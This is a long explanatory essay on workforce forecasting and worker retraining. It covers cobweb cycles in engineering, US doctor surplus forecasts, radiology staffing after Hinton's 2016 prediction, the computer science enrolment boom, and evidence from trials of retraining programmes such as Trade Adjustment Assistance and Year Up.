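The men with more general education were less likely to end up in manual and craft jobs, but the two groups did not differ significantly in unemployment or earnings. Romanians who had chosen vocational school did earn less than those who had chosen general school, but Malamud and Pop-Eleches concluded that this was mostly because the two kinds of school attracted different pupils. The result concerns secondary schooling, so it doesn't show whether an engineer with a broad degree would have done better than a specialist in, say, tractor engines. It suggests that the collapse of output, rather than vocational training itself, caused most of the hardship that vocational graduates suffered.

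After unification in 1990, West and East German education ministers agreed to treat most East German university degrees as equal to western ones without examining what the courses had taught. Employers still had to decide what any East German degree was worth. The ministers made an exception for courses built around the East German economic and social system. Holders of those degrees got recognition that they had studied at university level, but not the right to enter the corresponding western professions. The ministers also treated some technical degrees as equal to those from West Germany's more practical universities of applied sciences.

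*Forecasting Education and Training Needs in Transition Economies* (Campos, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) reports that when governments in the region abandoned central planning, they also dissolved the offices that had calculated future workforce needs, mostly without replacing them, and that "manpower planning" had become a discredited term. Within ten years, Czech, Polish and Slovenian researchers were working with western European institutes to bring forecasting back, this time as information for students and training providers. The researchers also wanted schools to teach broader occupations and general skills, so that workers would depend less on accurate forecasts.

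## Forecasting single professions: engineers, doctors, radiologists and programmers

In the 1970s, most western governments stopped fitting their whole education systems to a forecast, but they still decide how many doctors to train. One reason is that training takes so long. A British radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, spends about five years at medical school and two in general hospital posts. Specialty training then takes another 5.8 years on average, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The state also pays for most of the training places, so officials have to choose a number whether or not they have a forecast. And because of licensing rules, hospitals can use almost no one else to sign scan reports in a radiologist's place.

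Fixed coefficients are therefore a more reasonable assumption for doctors than for most workers. In engineering and computing, employers can hire more freely and students mostly choose their own courses. The danger is that thousands of students respond to the same salary at once and graduate together four years later.

### How a cobweb cycle works

Suppose an engineering degree takes four years and students choose it by looking at starting pay on the day they enrol. Pay depends on how many engineers graduate that year:

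Wage = 120 − 0.8 × supply

The wage is in thousands of dollars and supply is in hundreds of new graduates. The size of each new cohort, also in hundreds, equals the wage when its members enrolled. The market balances at 66.7, because a cohort of that size produces a wage of 66.7, which attracts another cohort of the same size.

Suppose an unusually small graduating class has pushed the wage up to 75.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if half the students ignore current pay and expect the balanced wage of 66.7.

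| Cohort | Wage at enrolment | Graduates | Wage at graduation | Graduates if half look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 59.5 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 66.4 |

The first cohort enrols when the wage is $75,600, but it has fallen to $59,500 by the time they graduate. The low wage discourages enrolment, and the next cohort is so small that its members earn $72,400. With a four-year degree, a full swing from shortage to surplus and back takes about eight years.

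The swings shrink because each extra hundred graduates lowers the wage by $800, and each $800 drop deters 80 students. Each cohort therefore lands on the opposite side of 66.7 from the previous one, at 80% of the distance. If each extra hundred graduates lowered the wage by $1,200 and the balance stayed at 66.7, the cohorts would go 75.6, 56.0, 79.5 and the swings would keep growing. The swings die out if the product of the two responses (the number of students deterred per extra graduate) is below one and grow if it is above one.

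When half the students look ahead, each swing is 40% as large as the one before. If all the students looked ahead, the first cohort would be 66.7 and the cycle would never start. A published forecast could give students this foresight, which is the best argument for using forecasts as careers advice. But if every student believed a bad forecast, they would all make the same mistake.

According to the National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), shortages are likely to end quickly when students can switch fields quickly, and to last longer when students lack information or need substantial retraining. Employers can also shorten the wait by hiring from abroad. In a later appendix on engineers, the National Academies explain that the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, which let the number of engineers change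 within about a year. The cycles became faster, with smaller changes in pay.

### American engineers and a shortage that never came

The cobweb model fits the history of American engineering well. Freeman applied it to the years 1948 to 1972 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In a 1988 thesis, Peter Syverson repeated the analysis, extended it to 1986, and found that the model followed first-year enrolment closely throughout. The most important influences were spending on research and development and engineers' starting pay relative to that of graduates in general.

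Economists disagree about how short-sighted the students were. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen used a rival model to argue in 2004 that students respond to career prospects in engineering, and so look further ahead than they do in Freeman's model. In both models, enrolment responds strongly to economic conditions, a response that forecasters often ignored.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, made a mistake of this kind in the late 1980s. Its analysts calculated that between 1985 and 2010 the country would produce 692,000 too few bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering. Later versions of the analysis put the figure at 675,000. The analysts saw that the number of college-age Americans would fall, and they measured the "shortfall" against the number of degrees universities awarded in the mid-1980s. They did not estimate how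 many scientists employers would want to hire.

The 692,000 degrees, spread over 25 years, come to about 28,000 a year. That would be a shortage only if employers kept needing as many new graduates as before and higher pay did not draw a larger share of the smaller generation into science. Politicians and journalists still repeated the figure as a forecast of missing scientists.

In December 1985 Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment had warned of the perils of projecting demand for scientists and engineers. By the early 1990s a House panel was investigating whether politics had influenced the NSF's prediction, as Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. Howard Wolpe, the congressman who criticised the figure, told The Scientist that it might be accurate but nobody had any reason to trust it.

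*NSF Review* (1992), by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the White House had requested the NSF's shortage study in 1984 and that several levels of NSF officials had approved it under the agency's usual internal procedures. This was a weak check, since an agency that funds science has an interest in a shortage of scientists. According to West's *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (1994), a panel of experts called the study "seriously flawed" and said that many fields had a surplus of trained people.

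Kuehn and Salzman describe an earlier false alarm in the 1950s, when Americans worried about a lack of engineers but economists found little evidence of a shortage in wages, employment and graduate numbers.

### How American doctors went from surplus to shortage

American medicine had the opposite problem, because the government acted on a forecast of too many doctors. By the National Academies' count, the number of doctors rose from 222,657 in 1970 to 461,405 in 1990, and the number per head rose by about 65%. Congress relied so heavily on forecasts of doctors that the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980) examined the assumptions of the two main models.

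The Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, which the federal government set up in 1976, later forecast a surplus of 70,000 doctors in 1990 and 145,000 in 2000.

| The committee's forecast | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors available | 536,000 | 643,000 |
| Surplus | 70,000 | 145,000 |
| Doctors needed (available minus surplus) | 466,000 | 498,000 |
| Doctors available per 100,000 people | 220 | 247 |
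| Doctors needed per 100,000 people | 191 | 191 |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows the forecast's weak point, which was the implied assumption that Americans would need no more doctors per head in 2000 than in 1990. The forecast also implied a population of about 260 million in 2000, but the census counted 281 million. Even at 191 doctors per 100,000, the extra 21 million people would have needed about 40,000 more doctors, over a quarter of the forecast surplus.

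Health Capital Consultants' *GMENAC* explains that the committee assumed doctors' workloads and procedures would stay the same. The committee missed the rise in caesarean births and organ transplants, and nobody had yet recognised AIDS. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, adds that forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s did not allow for people wanting more health care as their incomes rise.

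Medical organisations accepted the forecast and called for slower growth in the number of doctors. The Niskanen Center's *The Planning of U.S. Physician Shortages* lists the measures that followed, including cuts to federal medical scholarships and a moratorium on new medical schools from 1980 to 2005. In 1997 Congress also limited funding for residencies, the hospital training that new doctors must complete. Most of this funding comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. *US residency training before and after the 1997 Balanced Budget Act* (2008) describes a limit on Medicare funding for additional trainees, so hospitals could still add places at their own expense.

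The Association of American Medical Colleges, which had backed the warnings of a surplus, later forecast a shortage of 43,000 to 121,000 doctors by 2030. The high end is almost three times the low end, so the range is a poor guide to how many training places to open.

The forecast of demand was a large part of the error, because the cuts alone don't explain why the predicted surplus failed to appear by 2000. The 1997 limit came too late to prevent it, since most residencies take at least three years. The moratorium had longer to work, but existing schools kept producing doctors and the supply kept growing.

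The committee's defenders could answer that demand for doctors is a bad measure of need. The Niskanen Center thinks a country has too many doctors only when students start to prefer other careers. That test is sensible for engineers, but insured patients don't pay the full price of their care, and doctors help decide how much treatment patients get. Medicine could therefore stay well paid even with more doctors than patients need. The right number of doctors depends partly on how much health care a country should pay for, and the committee could not settle that with arithmetic.

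### England revises its plan before the students graduate

England's National Health Service (NHS) published its first Long Term Workforce Plan in June 2023. According to the Health Foundation, a British health charity, the NHS modelled demand over 15 years and warned of a shortfall of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37 if nobody acted. In *Record recruitment and reform to boost patient care* (2023), NHS England promised to double medical school places to 15,000 by 2031, increase training places for family doctors by half to 6,000, and provide 24,000 more nursing and midwifery places a year.

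Two years later, a new government announced a replacement plan in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025). The British Cardiovascular Society's *Implications of the NHS 10 Year Health Plan for education and training* says the new workforce plan will aim for fewer staff by 2035 than the 2023 plan projected. It will also cut international recruitment from 34% to less than 10% by 2035. NHS Employers' *Understanding the workforce implications in the 10 Year Health Plan* says the government intends to create 1,000 new specialty training posts.

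Ministers had promised the new workforce plan for 2025, but PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (December 2026) reported that it was now due in the new year. The government abandoned the staffing target before any student who started under it could become a doctor, because those who entered medical school in autumn 2023 will not qualify until 2028.

The new target may be better than the old one, but it depends on the NHS moving care out of hospitals. The Health Foundation points out that many of the government's near-term targets imply more hospital work. If the move is slow, England will need more hospital staff than the plan allows for, and fewer of them may come from abroad.

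British radiology shows that a forecast does little good if nobody pays for what it recommends. A 2020 review by Mike Richards, a former national cancer director, estimated that England needed another 2,000 radiologists by 2025. The NHS added fewer than half that many. Young doctors clearly want to join. The Royal College of Radiologists reports 11 applicants for every first-year training post in 2025, up from about four in 2013. Yet 38% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze that year. Departments spent £362 million on outside firms, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay for over 3,000 consultants (senior specialists).

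### Geoffrey Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 he said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

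This was a one-sentence manpower forecast, and its ten-year period has now ended. It predicted what a technology would do to a task, assumed that the number of jobs would change accordingly, and recommended zero training places.

The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016. Employers had 7,469 radiology vacancies in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure, $520,000, which is still 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

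If Britain had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, its last trainees would have finished around 2022. It would have none of its 2,137 current trainees to help replace the equivalent of 972 full-time consultants that the Royal College of Radiologists expects to retire by 2030.

Some people blame Hinton for the American shortage. Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* argues that his prediction scared students away. But according to its own figures, the share of American medical graduates applying for radiology had already fallen to a 25-year low of 3.8% in 2015, before his prediction, and it later recovered. The limit on residency funding is a better explanation. When Congress funded more places after 2021, only six of the first 200 went to diagnostic radiology. The forecast of too many doctors that led to this limit may have contributed more to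 the shortage of radiologists than Hinton's forecast did.

Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of those, 13% told the Royal College that it had reduced their workload and 15% that it had increased it, while the rest noticed no change. One radiologist complained that the software often misread stroke scans, which meant checking its readings and explaining the errors in the report. Some departments had installed their software only recently, so these answers may understate how much work the software will eventually save. American radiologists read an average of 49.1 scans a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, according to a study that Marit Health cites.

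Demand also kept growing. The number of complex scans in Britain rose by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultants rose by 3.9%. The Royal College puts the present shortfall at 32% and expects it to reach 40% by 2030.

Like the early manpower forecasts, that figure is very sensitive to productivity. If the two growth rates continue and each consultant handles the same number of scans, the shortfall grows from 32% to about 38%. If each consultant handles 1.9% more scans every year, which is the NHS's productivity target, the shortfall stays at 32%. The Royal College represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a high number, and it defines the shortfall by what it considers safe and effective care. But hospitals are hiring outside firms and patients are facing delays, which is good evidence that hospitals are short of staff.

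### Reading a mammogram and replacing a radiologist

Breast screening is one of the tasks where AI has done best. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. With AI support, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut the work of reading the scans by 44% (ecancer, January 2026).

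Computer aids for mammograms, an older technology, had also looked promising. American regulators approved them in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used them for about 74% of mammograms. Works in Progress describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the aids did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. The Swedish result is much stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned women to the two kinds of screening and followed them to see which cancers had been missed.

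The trial shows that AI can take over much of a task while improving the result. To estimate how many radiologists are needed, a planner must also know how much of their time the task takes. If a radiologist spends a tenth of the week reading screening mammograms, a 44% cut in that work frees 4.4% of the week, less than one year's growth in complex scans. The saving would also be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace.

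British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reading scans of all kinds. They spend the rest on work such as meetings about patients' treatment, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the reading time and the other work grew in line with the number of scans, the same consultants could handle 32% more scans. At current growth, demand would catch up in about five years. If AI did all the reading, they could handle 92% more, enough to cover more than eleven years of growth or to end the present shortfall with capacity to spare. Radiologists' other duties therefore protect them much better from modest automation of scan reading than from complete automation.

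Cheaper scanning can also increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. Imaging use per insured American patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress says no radiologists lost their jobs. That history doesn't explain the past decade, though, because output per radiologist has barely changed.

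Payment rules hold back full automation as well. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Governments and insurers can change these rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

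Hinton's advice was wrong for the students who heard it in 2016. That mistake is a weaker guide for doctors starting specialty training now, who will finish around 2032 and work into the 2060s with far more capable AI. Planners can limit the risk by favouring training that lets doctors change specialty, or by planning first for jobs that people can be trained for quickly. For example, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, than its size would suggest. A local hospital trains its own staff for the job in 18 months.

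### The computer science boom

While Hinton was advising against radiology, American politicians, companies and charities were urging young people to learn to code. In January 2016 President Barack Obama announced Computer Science for All, a plan to offer computer science to every pupil. Families wanted degrees that led to well-paid jobs, and colleges put up buildings and hired staff to meet the demand.

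MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of students on four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11% in a year, to 206,442. Early figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) show a further fall of 12.4% at four-year colleges this autumn. That would leave about 181,000 students, still a fifth more than in 2018. The same figures show computer science enrolment falling 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, while enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose 6.2%.

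Computer science graduations are falling later than national enrolment did. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14%, as Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*. But most of the 2026 graduates chose their college before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most students who enrolled at the 2024 peak will graduate in 2028.

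Department heads told MarketWatch that their students were struggling to find jobs, and cited layoffs at large technology companies. One 2026 graduate, Damia Sargent, was working as a cashier with $96,000 of student debt while looking for a job as a web developer. Her case illustrates how the training lag can hurt someone who picked a subject near the top of the boom, but payroll records of young workers are better evidence of how common this is.

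Colleges adjusted even more slowly than students. In 2018, Dartmouth College planned a $200 million building for computer science and other subjects. The number of computer science majors peaked at 263 in 2021, a year before the building opened, and had fallen to 212 by 2026. Several departments that hired permanent staff around 2023 now have more than they need, and colleges can't easily move tenured computer scientists to other fields, such as nursing.

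Computer science went through a similar boom and bust around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s, and enrolment later recovered. Aaron Reed, who runs the college Sargent attended, thinks the present fall could lead to a shortage of graduates if demand picks up. The cobweb model predicts such a shortage when underlying demand stays the same. But AI may have lowered demand for programmers permanently, in which case the number of jobs would settle at a lower level.

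These two explanations will be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose AI changes the wage formula in the earlier example to 102 − 0.8 × supply, and the balance falls from 66.7 to 56.7. The cohort of 66.7 already in college earns a wage of 48.7 on graduating. Only 48.7 students enrol next, and they earn 63.1 when they graduate. Pay rises by almost 30% between the two cohorts, although employers want fewer programmers than before at any given wage. If starting pay recovers around 2030, when this autumn's students graduate, colleges will need to see where pay and enrolment settle over several more cohorts before they rebuild their departments.

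## What trials and evaluations show about retraining displaced workers

A government that cannot forecast which jobs will disappear can wait and retrain the people who lose them. It still has to guess which jobs will be open when the course ends, but a six-month course needs a much shorter forecast than a four-year degree. The United States has retrained people on a large scale since 1962, and researchers have tested the results in dozens of randomised trials.

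### The automation debate of the 1960s

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation was making experienced workers unemployable. Congress responded with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, the first large federal retraining programme. It trained 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). Men mostly learned to be machinists, car mechanics or welders, and women learned clerical work.

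Unemployment then fell from about 7% in 1961 to about 4% in early 1966, mainly because the economy was growing. Many of the experienced workers Congress had worried about found jobs without retraining, so officials refocused the programme on poor and badly educated people who were still out of work. In 1966 a national commission on automation concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the earlier unemployment mostly on weak demand, and recommended public jobs and income support for people who could not find work even in a strong economy.

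Later programmes kept the focus on poverty. The programme that replaced the 1962 Act in 1973 subsidised entry-level public jobs for people on low incomes, and the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 also served mainly disadvantaged people. Congress did not open basic services to everyone until the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998. Most American trials have therefore tested training on people who had never had a secure job, rather than on those at risk of losing one, who are largely the subject of the debate about AI.

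### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Of the people who took part in the main federal programmes in 2023, 70% had jobs six months and a year after leaving. That figure can't show whether the programmes helped, because many participants would have found work anyway.

People usually enrol in retraining just after a setback such as a layoff. The economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed in 1978 that the earnings of people trained under the 1962 Act had dipped shortly before they enrolled. They would have recovered some of that loss even without training. The table shows three invented workers who all earned $40,000 at first.

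| Worker | Two years before | Year of enrolment | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job and retrained | $40,000 | $28,000 | $37,000 |
| Lost a job and did not retrain | $40,000 | $28,000 | $36,000 |
| Kept the job | $40,000 | $40,500 | $41,000 |

The course raised the first worker's earnings by $1,000, the difference between the first worker and the second. Comparing the first worker's pay before and after the course would give an estimate of $9,000. Comparing the first worker's rise in pay with that of the worker who kept the job would give $8,500, and comparing only their final pay would suggest that the course reduced the first worker's earnings by $4,000.

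A randomised trial offers training to people at random, so those who get the offer and those who don't should be alike in everything else, including motivation. An evaluator who can't randomise has to find untrained people who resemble the trainees, which is called matching. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared estimates from matching and similar methods with the results of a randomised trial and found that they often differed greatly.

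The data are much better now. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, 2026) used tax records covering all American adults to predict what 105,216 trainees would have earned without their courses. When they checked the method against 37 randomised trials, its errors were about as large as those of the trials. The method is useful because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 training programmes in the United States have ever been tested in a trial. Chetty leads an organisation that invests in training programmes, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the comparison with trials is a demanding test.

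### Small gains from ordinary programmes

The JTPA trial ran from 1987 to 1992 with more than 20,000 participants. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, reports that the trial found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. That is a little too negative, since even the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* acknowledges several positive results for adult women, though it considers them too small to matter for policy. It also reports that the programmes did little for men or young people. Heritage is a conservative think tank that argues against federal training, so it had no reason to exaggerate the gains for women.

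The WIA trial tested funding for training separately from other help. Local offices offered one group only basic services, a second group those services plus one-to-one counselling, and a third group both plus money for training. Counselling improved employment and earnings. Offering training money as well produced no further gain in the 30 months after enrolment. But people who weren't offered the money could still pay for a course in other ways, so the trial measured the value of the funding rather than of the training itself.

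The independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff produced the broadest summary, which combines 56 randomised American studies. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* reports that offering training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and work, puts the earnings gain at $800.

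For every 100 people offered training, two or three more end up with jobs than would have otherwise. A gain of $1,000 a year has to last thirteen years to cover a cost of $13,000, before interest. Roodman and Massenkoff calculate that the government recovers more than half its spending through taxes and lower benefits, and that the programmes roughly break even overall. These averages are per offer, so they understate the effect of training on those who attend. If only half the people offered a place took it up, a gain of $1,000 per offer would mean $2,000 per trainee.

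European results are similar. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Employment Training* (2016) reviewed almost 1,000 evaluations and reviews from Britain and other OECD countries, of which 71 evaluations met its standards. It concluded that adult training can modestly raise earnings and employment. The review left out apprenticeships and university courses, which many governments also use to retrain people.

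The federal government also spends far less on each trainee than the programmes in many trials did. Its current programme gives about 200,000 people a year training vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. About 40% of trainees prepare for low-paid support jobs, mostly in health care. The most common of these, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year, but the employment figures count a former office manager who takes one as a success.

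### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a better guide to what might happen to people displaced by AI, because everyone in it had lost a job. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who could show that imports had put them out of work. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied.

Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance reached opposite conclusions about its value. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, matched participants with other unemployed people who had similar records. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used differences in how readily Labor Department investigators approved applications.

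| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Workers studied | Laid off in 2005–06 | About 300,000, from 20 years of records |
| Comparison | Similar people on unemployment benefit | Workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Length of follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Earnings | Well behind at first, nearly level by year four | About $50,000 more in total |
| Value to society | A loss of $53,802 per participant | A return of 0% to 9.1% a year |

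Hyman's method works much like a lottery. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of cases and a strict one approves 60% of similar cases. If workers sent to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average over ten years, the extra 20% who got approval must account for all of that difference. The effect of approval is therefore $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000 per worker.

Hyman's estimate is more convincing than the 2012 study's, which relied on matching and so couldn't account for differences that nobody recorded. The workers in that study also left their courses just as the Great Recession began, while many in the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. Four years is also a short time to judge people who spent two or three of those years in class. Schochet's team acknowledged these problems.

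Training cost the government about $10,000 a year per worker and extended benefits another $15,000. Two years of both therefore cost about $50,000, as much as the worker gained, so Hyman's result is not a strong financial argument for the programme. Hyman considered the estimated return a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the benefits. The result applies mainly to borderline cases, where approval depended on which investigator handled the case.

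About a third of the earnings gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry, which is what a retraining programme should achieve. But the earnings gain shrank every year and had vanished by the tenth. It faded only in states where the training was short, and Hyman suspects the skills taught had become obsolete.

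The gains from longer courses may last longer. Leung and Pei (2023) matched unemployed workers in Ohio who enrolled in college with similar workers who didn't. The students earned 6% more after three to four years and 13% more after ten. People who choose college may be more ambitious, so some of this gain may not be due to the courses.

### Why TAA reached so few workers

In Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, argues that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) failed mostly because it left out the people it was meant for. Imports from China destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

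To qualify, workers at first had to show that imports due to trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and in the first six years officials approved none of the 26 applications. Congress loosened the rule in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then judged claims more harshly. Approval rates fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, and many workers stopped applying, perhaps because they thought the programme had closed.

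Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year, which made it hard to keep experienced staff. Some workers who qualified chose not to train because they couldn't find a good course or couldn't afford to go without a wage while training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers approved before then.

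A programme for workers displaced by AI would find it even harder to establish why someone lost their job. For trade, an investigator could compare a factory's sales with imports of the same product. But if an insurance company cuts 200 claims clerks after buying AI software, the reason could be the software, a bad year or a merger, and the company may prefer not to say which. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for everyone who loses a job, plus extra help for which people in badly affected occupations would qualify automatically. Anthropic's review, however, finds a case for something like TAA for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI, because it gives them time to recover.

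Leibenluft also describes an older alternative, the automation funds that some unions and employers negotiated in the 1960s and ran together with outside experts. The fund at the meatpacking company Armour had trouble placing workers in new jobs at first, but its managers learned to combine retraining with help with moving and existing government services. These funds offset only part of workers' losses, and they depended on strong unions, which few American office workers now have.

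### The programmes with large gains

A few programmes have done much better than average. They offer sectoral training, which is short training for particular occupations, designed with employers who are hiring for them. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed the four main trials of this approach, and J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022) summarises their paper. In an early version of the review, trainees earned 14% to 38% more than the control groups in the year after training.

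The programmes differ a good deal. Per Scholas trains people for IT jobs, and WorkAdvance tested it alongside three other providers. Project QUEST, which began in San Antonio in 1992, helps community college students gain qualifications in fields such as health care. Year Up gives young people six months of training, then a six-month paid internship.

The Year Up trial provides some of the best long-run evidence. It enrolled 2,544 low-income people aged 18 to 24 in eight cities. Social Programs That Work, a website that rates the evidence for social programmes, reports that participants' average earnings in the seventh year were 30%, or $8,251, higher than the control group's. Abt Global's *Building back better opportunities for young adults and businesses* (2021) puts the programme's cost at $28,290 per participant, three-fifths of which employers paid in fees for their interns. At $8,251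 a year, the extra earnings would cover the whole cost in about three and a half years.

Straight Talk on Evidence (2020) also counts Per Scholas and Project QUEST among the few programmes that produced large, lasting gains in good trials. A federal clearinghouse was less sure about Project QUEST and Year Up, but Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* defends both programmes by citing strong results in repeated trials.

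Chetty and colleagues offer a reason for the success. Programmes that placed more trainees in the industry they had trained for raised earnings the most, and the gains lasted even after people left those first jobs. A government could therefore check placements within months of a course ending, instead of waiting years for earnings data. But the effects varied widely between sites and years of the same programme, so a good result in one city does not guarantee one elsewhere.

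### Why the gains may not carry over

Sectoral programmes choose their trainees. Suppose 1,000 people apply to one and staff select the 300 who seem most motivated. A trial that randomly gives half of those 300 a place will fairly measure the course's effect on them, but not what it would do for the other 700. Year Up, for example, screens for motivation and interest in a career. A government that has to help everyone laid off when a call centre closes could not select people this way.

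*What Works at Scale?* finds that most recent trials tested small programmes in the largest cities, on people who were not typical of those needing training. Training 2 million people, one for each job lost to Chinese imports, would cost about $57 billion at Year Up's cost per person. Employers pay three-fifths of that cost, and would do so at this scale only if they wanted that many interns. According to Roodman and Massenkoff, attempts to copy the best programmes have often failed, partly because a provider can take years to win employers' trust and learn what they need.

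Local employers also have to need the trainees. If a city has 100 openings for IT technicians and 100 local candidates, a course that trains another 50 people may get all 50 hired, but 50 of the original candidates will then have to look elsewhere. A trial would record a large gain for the trainees and miss these losses, unless the displaced candidates happened to be in the control group.

All 37 trials Chetty's team used took place between 2000 and 2019, before employers could use today's AI. Per Scholas and Year Up prepare people for IT and finance, where AI can now do much of the entry-level work. Their methods may still work, but providers may need to apply them to different jobs.

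### How many trainees were displaced mid-career workers

The Year Up trial enrolled 2,544 people, all aged 24 or under, so none was a displaced mid-career worker. The other sectoral trials mostly enrolled low-income adults without a degree. Some had lost jobs, but the programmes did not select them for that. The 56 trials in Anthropic's review also mainly covered young or low-income jobseekers, who trained for work such as nursing assistance, IT support and welding. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sectoral programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to regain their old pay.

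A $5,000 rise in annual pay is a large improvement for someone earning $20,000. But an accountant who goes from earning $90,000 to $45,000 in a new occupation has still lost half their income, even if they would have earned only $40,000 without the retraining course.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.6 million spells of federally funded training and compares trainees with similar people who got only help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from less exposed occupations. Among exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29% less than those who took more general training. A later version of the paper, with data to 2024, finds that the returns for highly exposed workers rose sharply over the period.

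*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), by Jacobs and a co-author, is less encouraging. It uses over 23 million records from the same federal system. Few participants moved into work that was harder to automate, and many went back to their old field. Wages often rose, but perhaps only because they were recovering from the dip before enrolment. The two studies are compatible, since a course can raise someone's pay without moving them into work that is harder to automate. The study by Hyman's team is better evidence on pay because it has a comparison group, although its trainees chose to train and may have been more determined than the people who only looked for work.

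### Wage insurance and help with finding a job

Some displaced workers would do better to take a new job at once, even at lower pay, than to retrain. Wage insurance makes up part of the lost pay. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over without requiring them to train. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A machinist whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

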